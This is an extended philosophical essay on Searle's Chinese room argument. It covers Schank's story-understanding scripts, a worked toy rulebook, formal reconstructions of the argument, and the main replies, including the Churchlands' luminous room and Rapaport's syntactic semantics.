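# The Chinese Room Argument and Its Main Replies

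## The thesis Searle attacked and the terms of the debate

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind. Its conclusion is that running a computer program can never by itself give a machine understanding, however closely its answers match those of a person who understands. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, devised it in response to researchers who believed their programs already understood simple stories. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, where he followed English instructions for matching Chinese characters by shape and so answered questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

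Searle's paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that circulates an article among other researchers before publication and prints their comments beside it. Twenty-seven cognitive science researchers commented on the paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and Searle replied to them. In the article, he had already addressed half a dozen objections he had heard while presenting the argument at universities. He restated the argument in a book in 1984, and in January 1990 *Scientific American* ran a new version by Searle followed by a rebuttal from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing research project of refuting Searle. The argument had a forerunner in Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until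 a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He held that the visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception.

### Strong and weak AI

Searle called the view he opposed strong AI and distinguished it from a more cautious view, which he called weak AI. He did not object to weak AI, which holds that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because a psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to state it precisely and can then test it. Meteorologists likewise use computers to simulate storms, without taking the simulations for real storms.

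Strong AI consists of two claims. The first is that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. The second is that the program explains how human beings understand. The first could be true without the second, since a machine might understand in a way quite unlike the human one. Searle thought his example refuted the first claim outright. He was more guarded about the second, and allowed that some program might turn out to play a part in human understanding, though he saw no reason so far to believe it.

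Searle attacked the claim that a programmed computer can literally understand. People say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that an adding machine can add but not divide. Searle took such remarks as metaphors that come naturally because tools serve human purposes. He accepted that understanding has degrees, since he understood stories well in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he thought his argument needed only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence. He grouped the programmed computer with the car and the adding machine, and described its understanding as zero, not partial. He cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, as holding the view he opposed, because they had claimed in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

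Searle held that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He attributed their thinking to what he called their causal powers, meaning whatever in their biology produces mental states, and he accepted that an artificial device with equivalent powers could think too. But he denied that a device could acquire those powers merely by running a program.

### Schank's story programs

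Searle's main example was the work of the AI researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. He chose their work because he knew it best, but he wrote that his argument did not depend on its details. He said the same reasoning would apply to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s; to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing a world of toy blocks; and to any simulation of human thought on a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer.

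Stories leave most things out, and readers fill the gaps from what they know about the world. Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, proposed to give a program that knowledge in the form of scripts. A script is a stored sequence of actions that makes up a familiar situation, in which each action creates the conditions for the next. Schank sketched one for restaurants from the customer's point of view, with roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and with four scenes:

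| Scene | Steps in the script |
|---|---|
| Entering | go in, find a table, go to it, sit down |
| Ordering | receive the menu, look at it, decide, tell the waitress |
| Eating | receive the food, eat it |
| Exiting | ask for the check, tip the waitress, go to the cashier, pay, leave |

Each step is one of a few kinds of primitive act, such as PTRANS for going somewhere, ATRANS for handing something over, MTRANS for telling and INGEST for eating. Words such as "restaurant" and "diner" trigger the script, but only when the context is someone's plan to eat. A sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant should not trigger it.

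One of Schank's sample stories shows how the script works. John goes into a restaurant. He orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless. He asks the waitress to yell at the chef for him. The first sentence of the story matches the start of the script's entering scene. The second matches the end of the ordering scene and the end of the eating scene, and adds how the meal turned out. The complaint fits nowhere in the restaurant script, so a smaller script for complaining handles it. The finished representation contains the whole restaurant script, filled in with what the story states and what must also have been true, such as that John sat down. No earlier sentence mentions the waitress or the chef, but the script already includes them, which accounts for the word "the" before each.

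Searle used two similar stories as an illustration. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, though neither mentions eating. Searle granted that Schank's machines could print answers of this sort. In the script's ordinary sequence of events, eating comes between the arrival of the food and the payment, so a program that finds a contented customer paying his bill can infer that he ate. Schank counted eating and paying as the two parts that define a restaurant visit, and the angry customer departs from the ordinary sequence before he has paid.

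The Yale group's program for applying scripts, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), had a narrow range. Schank worked out the theory with the psychologist Robert Abelson, and in *Plans* they conceded that nobody could put in enough scripts to cover every possible story. Schank had already given an example that no script would handle: John wants to become chief supervisor at his plant, and decides to go and get some arsenic. A reader has no stored routine for becoming a supervisor, but can work out John's plan from general knowledge of what people want and what they will do to get it. Schank wanted programs to have a stock of such plans as well.

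Whether this work amounted to strong AI depends on what the group meant by "understand". In *What Makes SAM Run*, a paper from the same laboratory, Lehnert describes SAM as a program that models processes in story understanding, a description that a believer in weak AI could accept. Schank went further in 1978, writing that SAM understands stories in the domains it has knowledge of, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But by "understands" he meant that SAM can "create a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what took place. In that sense, the claim is modest and probably true. The filled-in script for John's visit is such a chain, and a program could build it without knowing what a hamburger is. Schank was also inconsistent about what did the understanding. He attributed it to the computer in the title of his 1978 paper but to the program in the text, a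 difference that Searle's critics later used in their arguments.

One could therefore object that Searle refuted something Schank had never quite asserted. The objection has some force for the claim about machines, but much less for the claim about people. Schank's 1975 paper presents scripts as a theory of human memory, which children acquire through repeated experience, and concludes that there can be little understanding of stories without scripts and plans. This claim about how people understand is what Searle meant by the program explaining the human ability.

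Schank himself later took a much dimmer view of what programs could do. Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, begins with the words "Machines cannot think." He discusses Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Given a clue about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904, Watson answered with a leg and lost the point, because the oddity was that the leg was missing. Schank's diagnosis was that Watson had the names of body parts but no idea what would count as odd in a gymnast. He was no kinder to his own current project, a program that offers people a relevant story from a large collection of recorded ones. Human indexers had to work out what each story meant, after which the computer only matched one index against another, and so "it doesn't know what it is saying". (The Stanford Encyclopedia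 attaches that remark to Watson, but in the essay it describes Schank's own program.)

Schank thus came close to Searle's verdict on existing machines, but for a different reason. He complained that programs lacked particular abilities, such as knowing why things happen and predicting what follows from an action, which a better program might have. Searle meant his claim to hold for every program, including one whose answers nobody could fault.

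### Functionalism and computationalism

Strong AI drew support from functionalism, a theory of mind that philosophers had developed over the two decades before 1980. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, which consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a rubber wedge, a brick and a heavy dictionary can all be doorstops, because being a doorstop is a matter of holding a door open. On this account, pain is whatever state is typically caused by damage to the body and makes the creature try to get rid of it.

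The main rival to functionalism was the identity theory, which holds that a mental state is a certain kind of brain state. If pain is the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber, then an alien without C-fibers cannot be in pain, however badly hurt it is and however it behaves. Functionalists thought this view was too narrow. They argued that different physical states, whether in nerve tissue or in some alien chemistry, can play the same role, a feature of mental states that philosophers call multiple realizability. Functionalists also disagreed with the behaviorists, who had tried to explain the mind in terms of outward behavior alone. Functionalists held that the internal processes between input and output matter too.

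Computationalists accept functionalism and add that the roles that matter are steps in a computation, meaning the processing of information according to rules. Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and David Lewis were among the main developers of this view. Computers made the idea easy to grasp, because the same program can run on machines with quite different hardware.

Strong AI follows if understanding a story consists in being in states with certain causal roles, and if those roles are computational. A program could then specify the roles, and any machine running it, whether made of neurons or transistors, would have states that occupy them. The machine would therefore understand the story in the same sense that a person does. Strong AI's claim about people also follows, because writing the program would mean specifying what human understanding consists in.

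Searle ran the same reasoning in reverse. If something could run the right program and still not understand, one of the suppositions must be false. A functionalist might accept this without giving up functionalism as a whole, by deciding that the roles include interactions with the outside world that no program can guarantee, or that some of what the brain does is not computation. Critics also used multiple realizability, which functionalists counted as a strength, against functionalism by asking whether an arrangement of water buckets with the right organization could really be in pain.

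### Tests, symbols and aboutness

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. A customer who wonders whether an employee or a program is replying in a shop's help window is in roughly the judge's position. Turing wanted the judge to see only text so that prejudice about what the machine was made of could not determine the verdict. A functionalist can still find the test too lenient, because it ignores how the machine arrives at its replies. The machines that people now converse with in this way are mostly large language models, of which ChatGPT is the best known. A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple adjustable units, that engineers train on text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and usually train further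 to hold conversations.

Searle's case against the Turing test rests on a distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax, as he used the word, covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and changing them by shape alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. Someone who knows no Finnish can alphabetize a Finnish shopping list, which is a syntactic task, but bringing home milk because the list has *maito* on it takes semantics. Logicians separate the two when they build an artificial language. They first specify the symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and only afterwards, if at all, assign the symbols an interpretation.

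Meaning in turn leads to intentionality, which in philosophy is the property of being about something. A belief about hamburgers and a wish for one both have it. The term has no special connection to doing things on purpose. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century psychologist who revived it from medieval philosophy, took intentionality to be the mark of the mental.

Searle distinguished between original and derived intentionality, or aboutness. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality because it is about milk only if people write and read it that way. The shopper's wish for milk has original intentionality because it is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle held that a computer's states, like the word on the list, have only derived intentionality. Programmers and users can treat the states as being about restaurants, but they are not about anything by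 themselves.

Not everyone accepts this division. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that all intentionality is derived, including that of human thoughts, because crediting anything with beliefs means adopting a useful way of predicting what it will do. Others think that a physical object can be about something without an interpreter. A photograph of Turing is still of him even if everyone who looks at it takes him for somebody else, because the picture is causally connected to him. If that is the right model, a computer's states could be about restaurants if they had the right connections with restaurants, though whether any computer has such connections is a further question.

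## The thought experiment, step by step

Searle presented the room as a way to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. Strong AI is easy to test this way because, according to strong AI, understanding comes from running the right program, whatever runs it. A person can run a program by hand. If strong AI is true, a person who runs a program for understanding Chinese should then understand Chinese, and people can normally tell whether they understand a language. Nobody can look inside one of Schank's computers and see whether it understands a story, but anyone can imagine doing the computer's work and ask what they would learn from it.

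### Turing's paper machine

The idea of a person doing a computer's work predates 1980. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a "paper machine", a man carrying out a set of written rules. Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and a rubber who keeps strictly to the rules is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had written such instructions during the Second World War for human "computers" working on German codes, who did not need to know what their calculations were for.

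Turing ended the report with a small experiment, which Łupkowski (2019) quotes and analyzes in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*. A and C are two rather poor chess players, and a third person, B, operates a paper machine that plays chess. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which, and added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment.

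Łupkowski argues that this was a prototype of the Turing test, since C has the job that Turing later gave to the judge. It also resembles the Chinese room, with chess moves in place of Chinese. Turing was interested in what C could tell from the moves, and Searle in what someone in B's position understands. Turing advised choosing a mathematician and chess player as B so that the game would go fairly fast. But the rules would produce the same moves even if B had never heard of chess and a string such as "N–QB7" meant nothing to him.

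### Three batches of Chinese

The operator in the 1980 paper is Searle himself. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell written Chinese from written Japanese. The people outside the room first give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then give him a third batch with more English rules, for matching its symbols to the first two batches and for handing back certain symbols in return. He understands the rules, but they identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle meant by calling the symbols "formal".

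Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the set of English rules "the program". The batches correspond to the parts of Schank's system, in which a stored script supplies what a story leaves out. Searle later simplified the set-up. In a 1999 version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator receives questions and returns answers using boxes of Chinese symbols, which serve as a database, and a book of instructions.

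Searle also assumed that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and the operator so good at following them, that nobody reading the answers could distinguish them from a native speaker's. No program of the time came close to this. But without this assumption, a defender of strong AI could say that the operator fails to understand only because his program is crude.

For comparison, the people outside also give the operator stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English. A judge who saw only the answers would miss this difference, which is why Searle thought the example counted against the Turing test.

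The comparison also bears on strong AI's second claim, that the program explains how people understand. Its supporters would have to say that when Searle understands an English story, he is only doing more of what he does with the Chinese symbols. Searle admitted he had not disproved this, but he found it incredible. He thought it seemed plausible because people assume that someone could write a program to match a native speaker's answers, and that native speakers are themselves, at some level of description, running a program.

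### A rulebook with four rules

Searle did not write out any rules, so it is easy to lose sight of how little they require the operator to know. A miniature rulebook can handle his two hamburger stories if a single Chinese character stands for each event. The first batch is a card with the characters 点来吃付. The story of the pleased customer is a slip with 点来好付 on it, and the story of the angry customer is a slip with 点来焦走. The question is a third slip, 吃了吗. The operator has four rules:

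1. Of the characters that appear on both the story slip and the card, find the one furthest to the right on the card. Copy the card onto a blank strip, from its left end up to and including that character.
2. Take the first character on the question slip and look for it on the strip.
3. If it is there, write that character followed by 了 and hand the result out.
4. If it is not there, write 没 followed by that character and hand the result out.

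For the pleased customer, the work goes like this:

| Rule | What the operator does | What he knows | What he does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that 付 is the shared character furthest to the right, and copies 点来吃付 | He has copied the whole card | The slip tells of a man who ordered, got his food, liked it and paid. The copy adds that he ate |
| 2 | Looks for 吃 on the strip and finds it | It is the third shape along | Someone has asked whether the man ate |
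| 3 | Writes 吃了 and hands it out | Rule 3 applied, so he can skip rule 4 | He has answered "he ate", which is correct |

The angry customer ordered, got his food, found it burnt and left. The only characters his slip shares with the card are 点 and 来, so the strip reads 点来. The operator does not find 吃 on it, so he follows rule 4 and hands out 没吃 ("he did not eat"), which is also correct.

The same rules give the right answers to 付了吗, "did he pay?", for both stories. But they give a wrong answer if someone asks 走了吗, "did he leave?", about the angry customer, who stormed out of the restaurant. The character 走 is not on the strip, so the operator hands out 没走, "he did not leave". The operator cannot tell that this answer is any worse than the others. A fifth rule would fix this by having him also copy onto the strip any characters on the story slip that are missing from the card, and he could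 follow it without ever learning that anything had been wrong.

A curious operator might notice that he sends out 没 only when a character is missing from the strip, and guess that it means "not". But the rules don't require him to guess, and they work just as well if he never wonders what 没 means.

We can learn little from four rules about a rulebook that could produce a native speaker's conversation. Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, complains that Searle left too many details for his audience to fill in. Readers fill them in differently and so disagree about which reply is decisive. Damper thinks this is why the debate had gone on for more than two decades without a result.

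### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the argument as a reductio ad absurdum, a form of argument that refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
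3. Therefore strong AI is false.

To check that the conclusion follows, suppose that strong AI is true. Then some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. If the operator runs that program, the first premise implies that he comes to understand Chinese and the second implies that he does not, so the supposition must be false.

The reasoning is valid only if "anything that runs it" includes any system that could run the program, even if it never does. The second premise is about what could happen, so it could be true even if every system that ever ran the program had understood Chinese. A believer in strong AI can hardly object to this reading, because on that view understanding consists in running the program. The second premise must also hold for whatever program the believer picks, or he could reply that Searle had tried the wrong one. Searle saw this and wrote,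 "I can have any formal program you like, but I still understand nothing."

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everything that runs a program, but it does not show that Schank's computer understands nothing. Searle also drew that conclusion, arguing that the computer has nothing more than he has when he handles the Chinese symbols. Defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to the computer's circuits, which Searle lacks, because they hold that understanding depends on the program, whatever material runs it. Searle's reasoning therefore leaves it possible that a computer understands because of something other than its program.

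The more serious difficulty is deciding what runs the program. The second premise is about the operator, but a critic can say that the operator, rulebook, symbols and scratch paper run the program together, just as a computer's processor needs the rest of the machine to run one. The second premise would then have to be about the whole arrangement, and the operator's knowledge that he doesn't understand Chinese would not establish it. Schank sometimes described the computer as understanding and sometimes the program, which left room for still other readings.

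The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that if a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, it does not follow that his employer has none there. This is a point about logic, and Copeland does not claim that the room understands anything. Damper objects that organizations own things only because company law lets them stand in for individuals, and that the Chinese room has no parallel to this. He is right about that, but the example only has to show that what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. Searle answered by having the operator memorize the rulebook, so that no larger system remains.

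Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, sets the argument out in nine steps and finds a similar gap. The first six steps describe the thought experiment and support only the conclusion that the man in the room lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states. To conclude that handling symbols can never be enough for a mind, Searle needs a further premise that links this man's ignorance to the general claim. Shaffer thinks that premise is false. He imagines a world almost exactly like ours, except that a law of nature makes meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, and he adds that ours may be such a world. The gap is real, but the imagined world weakens Searle's argument less than Shaffer supposes. Computers there would understand because of their programs and the special law, and Searle denied only that the program is enough by itself.

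In 2006 Damper fitted the argument to a general pattern for thought experiments that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had published in 1992. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, report the result, which consists of five statements that supposedly cannot all be true:

1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then a certain claim about implementing the Chinese program is necessarily true.
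3. If that claim were true and Searle carried out the program by hand, answering like a native speaker, he would understand Chinese.
4. Searle could not possibly understand Chinese in this way.
5. Searle could possibly carry out the program by hand and answer like a native speaker.

The list helps sort the replies to Searle by which statement each one rejects. Searle himself rejects the first. Critics who believe that something other than the operator would understand Chinese can reject the third. Those who think the operator would understand it reject the fourth, and those who think nobody could perform the feat reject the fifth.

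Mulder and Muller also show that the five statements are, strictly speaking, consistent. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, a statement about what would happen if something were so counts as true when the "if" part holds only in possible worlds too unlike ours to be relevant. The third statement could be true for this reason alone, in which case it would imply nothing about what Searle could understand. An additional premise rules this out, and Mulder and Muller cannot imagine anyone arguing against it.

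### What Searle did not claim

Searle closed his paper with questions about what could think, and repeated that machines can and that a man-made one might. He thought it was an empirical question whether a man-made machine could think with a chemistry unlike the brain's, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. He agreed that a digital computer could think, but in a trivial sense, because he counted anything correctly described as running a program as a digital computer, including people. He answered no only when he asked whether something could think solely because it was running the right program.

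Searle noted that he was not attributing strong AI to Schank. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees but thought that the room's operator clearly had none. Some critics doubted that this was so clear. Schank's collaborator Robert Abelson asked at what point a person stops merely manipulating rules and really understands. Damper took up this question by recalling how he learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. But he conceded that a schoolchild has a teacher who encourages understanding, while the operator does not even know that he is answering questions.

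## The argument that syntax does not suffice for semantics

In 1980 Searle argued from a single case, a man who runs a program for Chinese but understands no Chinese. He later added a more general argument, which starts from premises about the nature of programs and minds and does not mention a room. If it works, a program alone cannot produce a mind, and critics cannot answer the argument by redesigning the room.

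Searle (1984), in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his book *Minds, Brains and Science*, set the argument out in four premises. He called them axioms and put them in a different order in the *Scientific American* article, Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). Three of the premises lead to the main conclusion:

| Step | 1984 wording | 1990 wording | Searle's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
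| About programs | "Computer programs are entirely defined by their formal, or syntactical, structure" | "Computer programs are formal (syntactic)" | This is what "program" means |
| About minds | "Minds have mental contents; specifically, they have semantic contents" | "Human minds have mental contents (semantics)" | Thoughts are obviously about things |
| About syntax | "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics" | "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics" | In 1984, a conceptual truth; in 1990, something the room demonstrated and also, "at one level", true by definition |
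| Conclusion | "No computer program by itself is sufficient to give a system a mind" | "Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds" | It follows from the other three |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates a three-premise version with the word "constitutive" to 1984, but the 1984 premises use the simpler wording.) The remaining premise, that brains cause minds, is not needed for this conclusion.

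Searle denied that syntax is constitutive of meaning, or what meaning consists in. He also denied that it is sufficient for meaning, so having syntax does not guarantee having meaning. These are different claims. Losing one's head, for example, is sufficient for death, but it is not what death consists in.

### From programs to running programs

The conclusion follows from the premises. If some program were enough by itself for a mind, it would also be enough for contents, because minds have contents. But if a program has only syntax of its own, then syntax would be enough for contents, which the premise about syntax rules out.

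This reasoning requires programs to have only syntax. The 1990 wording is too weak for that, because something formal can have other properties. A sonnet, for example, has a fixed number of lines and is also about something. The 1984 wording comes closer, but a definition can leave out properties that the thing has. A post office prices letters by size and weight, but the letters still have contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey similarly argues that the symbols a computer programmer specifies by shape can also have meanings that are not part of the specification. Searle could accept this and reply that the meanings must then come from somewhere other than the program.

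A larger problem is that "program" can mean an abstract set of instructions or the process of carrying them out. Searle stressed that programs are abstract and have no physical properties of their own. His conclusion is easy to accept for programs in that sense, since, as Dennett points out, a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. But believers in strong AI attribute understanding to machines that run programs, and Searle was attacking their view. He began the 1990 article by asking whether a machine could think just by implementing a program, and the last of his 1984 conclusions is also about implementation. He therefore moves from a premise about abstract programs to a conclusion about a physical process. David Chalmers parodies this shift by arguing that a recipe, being only syntax, can never produce a crumbly cake.

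In 1980 Searle argued that any causal properties a program has in one machine, beyond carrying out its formal steps, will be missing when it runs in another. Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If paper and stones can run the same program as a silicon computer, then any further causal properties the silicon adds are not part of the program.

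But machines that run the same program share more than an abstract pattern. In each of them, one state causes the next, and a different input would have caused a different state. When the operator with the four-rule rulebook receives the angry customer's slip, he writes 没吃, but he would have written 吃了 if he had received the pleased customer's slip. This causal organization is physical, but it doesn't depend on a particular material, so silicon, paper and a man can all have it. A functionalist thinks that understanding consists in having enough organization of the right kind. He may be wrong, but Searle cannot refute him by calling the organization "syntax".

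Few people dispute that minds have contents. Searle supported the claim by pointing out that people can express the belief that it is raining in any number of languages and notations, so the belief cannot be any one string of shapes. Some critics replied that semantics is a prescientific illusion and that brains, too, contain only syntax. If they are right, computers and people do not differ in this respect, but only because people do not understand anything in Searle's sense either.

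### What supports the premise about syntax

Searle's argument depends mostly on the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics, and he was not consistent about why we should believe it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not the same as semantics and not sufficient for it. These are two claims, and only the first is easy. Being a square is not the same as being a rectangle, yet it is sufficient for being one. In *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000), the computer scientist William Rapaport accepts the first claim, and reports that he spends hours every semester teaching students the difference between syntax and semantics, but he argues that syntax does suffice for semantics.

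The practice of logicians seems to give Searle better support. They build an artificial language before they interpret it, and they need a separate proof that its rules never lead from true statements to false ones. A system of symbols can therefore have a complete syntax and no meaning. But this shows only that symbols on a page don't have meaning by themselves. It leaves open whether a machine's activity could produce meaning, because the states of a running computer, unlike a logician's symbols, cause other states, and some also have causes outside the machine.

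The room could supply something logicians cannot, a case of the right syntax with no understanding, which would show that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The room is such a case only if nothing in it understands Chinese, and some critics hold that the operator, rulebook and symbols understand it together. Searle answered them in 1984 by saying that the whole system has no way to get from the syntax to the semantics. This answer is circular if the premise about syntax rests on the room, because the room supports the premise only if the system does not understand, and the premise is Searle's reason for saying that it does not. His other answer, in which the operator memorizes the rulebook, avoids this circularity.

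According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dennett also suspects that Searle confuses the claim that meaning cannot come from syntax with the claim that consciousness of meaning cannot come from syntax. The operator's report that the symbols mean nothing to him is good evidence only for the second claim.

I think Searle's premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics looks stronger than it is because he moves between two readings of it. The first is true by definition, but it means only that shape and meaning are different notions. The second is a claim about everything a running program could produce. That claim is strong enough to support his conclusion, but it is no more secure than the Chinese Room thought experiment.

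### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related charge in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), published in the same issue of the magazine. They agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but denied that this shows that handling symbols never produces meaning. AI researchers were trying to find out whether the right arrangement of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce a mind, and the Churchlands argued that assuming at the start that it would not begged the question against them. They wrote that the premise about syntax carries 90 percent of the weight of a conclusion almost identical to it.

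They then constructed a parallel argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

The Churchlands imagine a critic using this argument shortly after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are identical. To support the third step, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is visibly dark. The critic finds it inconceivable that a person could make light just by moving forces around.

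Maxwell might object that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. At one stroke a second, the waves would be some 300,000 kilometers long, while visible light has wavelengths shorter than a thousandth of a millimeter. The critic would reply that the theory is stated only in terms of moving forces, and the room has those. Maxwell could then say, correctly, that the room is full of light too weak for human eyes to see, but his audience would laugh at him.

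The Churchlands think Maxwell has only three replies left: that the third step of the argument is false and begs the question, that the experiment shows nothing either way about the nature of light, and that only research can settle whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does. They recommend the same response to a believer in strong AI. Highly intelligent people have often been unable to imagine what turned out to be true. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, for example, found it unintelligible that sound could be waves in the air.

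Searle answered that the analogy fails because the explanation of light is entirely causal. Electromagnetic radiation has physical effects, which scientists could investigate. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no such effects and can only cause the next step of the program when the machine is running. He also saw no point in waiting for further research into zeros and ones, since their only relevant properties are abstract and already well known.

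Searle posed a dilemma for the Churchlands. If they take syntax to be abstract, it has no causal powers, so their analogy with electromagnetism fails. If they mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, the analogy holds but does not support strong AI. Searle's computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness in the same way. But the consciousness would then come from the hardware, which strong AI treats as irrelevant.

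This answer fails as a refutation because it leaves out the causal organization shared by machines running the same program. Searle almost concedes the point when he allows that symbols cause the next step of a running program. An hour-long conversation in Chinese would take an enormous number of such steps, each depending on the ones before. Researchers might discover that a process organized this way has contents, or that it has none, but they could not learn which from knowing everything about zeros and ones, just as Maxwell's critic could not have learned what light is from knowing that magnetism is a force.

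Calling his premise a logical truth does not help Searle, because two quite different concepts can apply to the same thing. Maxwell's critic could also have called it a logical truth that forces do not suffice for luminance, since understanding the two words in 1864 was not enough to work out that one was a case of the other.

One weakness of the parody is that Maxwell had good evidence for his theory. He had calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves and found that it matched the speed of light. No one has had comparable success in deriving the meaning of a thought from a description of a program. The Churchlands themselves did not expect a conventional symbol-handling program to produce a mind, because such programs were bad at things brains do quickly and well. Their parody undermines Searle's claim to have a proof, but it gives no reason to think that a computer understands.

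### Meaning from relations among symbols

Searle also argued that formal symbols cannot have meanings of their own. Suppose the operator gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window decides they are predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which meaning the system now has, and saw no limit to the number of interpretations people could give it.

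The rules in the miniature rulebook fit trains as well as they fit hamburgers. The four characters on the operator's card could stand for four stations on a railway line instead of ordering, being served, eating and paying. The pleased customer's slip would then describe a train that someone saw at the first, second and fourth stations. Asked about the third, the operator correctly answers that the train passed through it. The angry customer's slip would describe a train that reached the second station, overheated and turned back. Asked about the third station, he correctly answers that the train did not pass it. The mistake carries over too, since he will wrongly deny that the second train turned back.

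Believers in conceptual role semantics would say that four rules are too few to fix a meaning. They hold that an expression's meaning is its role in a whole system of expressions, which consists of what leads to it and what it leads to. The word "and" supports their view. Someone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and who joins two statements with "and" when she accepts both, has little left to learn about the word.

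The Stanford Encyclopedia extends the idea to a computer's word for the kiwi. A state of the machine could represent kiwis because it is connected to states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored pictures of kiwis. The state for "flightless" could in turn get its meaning by combining a symbol for "not" with one for being able to fly. A large enough network of such states would be a sort of mental dictionary. The states could have meaning even if neither the machine nor anyone else knew what they meant, so the operator's ignorance would prove nothing. Other philosophers look for meaning in causal connections with the outside world, an idea that underlies the robot reply.

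Rapaport developed his own version over three decades. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), he argued that understanding language requires a certain kind of semantics, that this semantics is itself symbol manipulation, and that computers can therefore have it. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002), he identified the theory as a form of conceptual role semantics.

His first step is to bring meanings inside the system. People usually think of semantics as a relation between symbols and something else, such as the word "hamburger" and hamburgers. But when a person connects the word with the hamburger she sees, her brain connects one internal state with another. A computer could likewise link its symbol for the word to a symbol for the thing. Both symbols are inside the system, so the relation between them is syntactic.

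Rapaport describes understanding as making sense of one domain in terms of another, as a beginner makes sense of French in terms of English. She might make sense of English in terms of a third domain, but this cannot go on forever. Eventually she must understand some system in terms of itself, by knowing how its parts relate to one another. Rapaport calls this syntactic understanding. He adds that a theory of how a person understands needs only her own internal point of view, not an outsider's view of how her symbols match the world.

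In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), Rapaport argued that a computer could come to understand language as Keller did. Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, learned words that her teacher spelled into one hand, in one famous case while water ran over the other. Rapaport treats this as linking one internal item to another. Searle's supporters can reply that one of those items was the feeling of cold water, and that nobody has shown that a symbol in a computer can replace that feeling.

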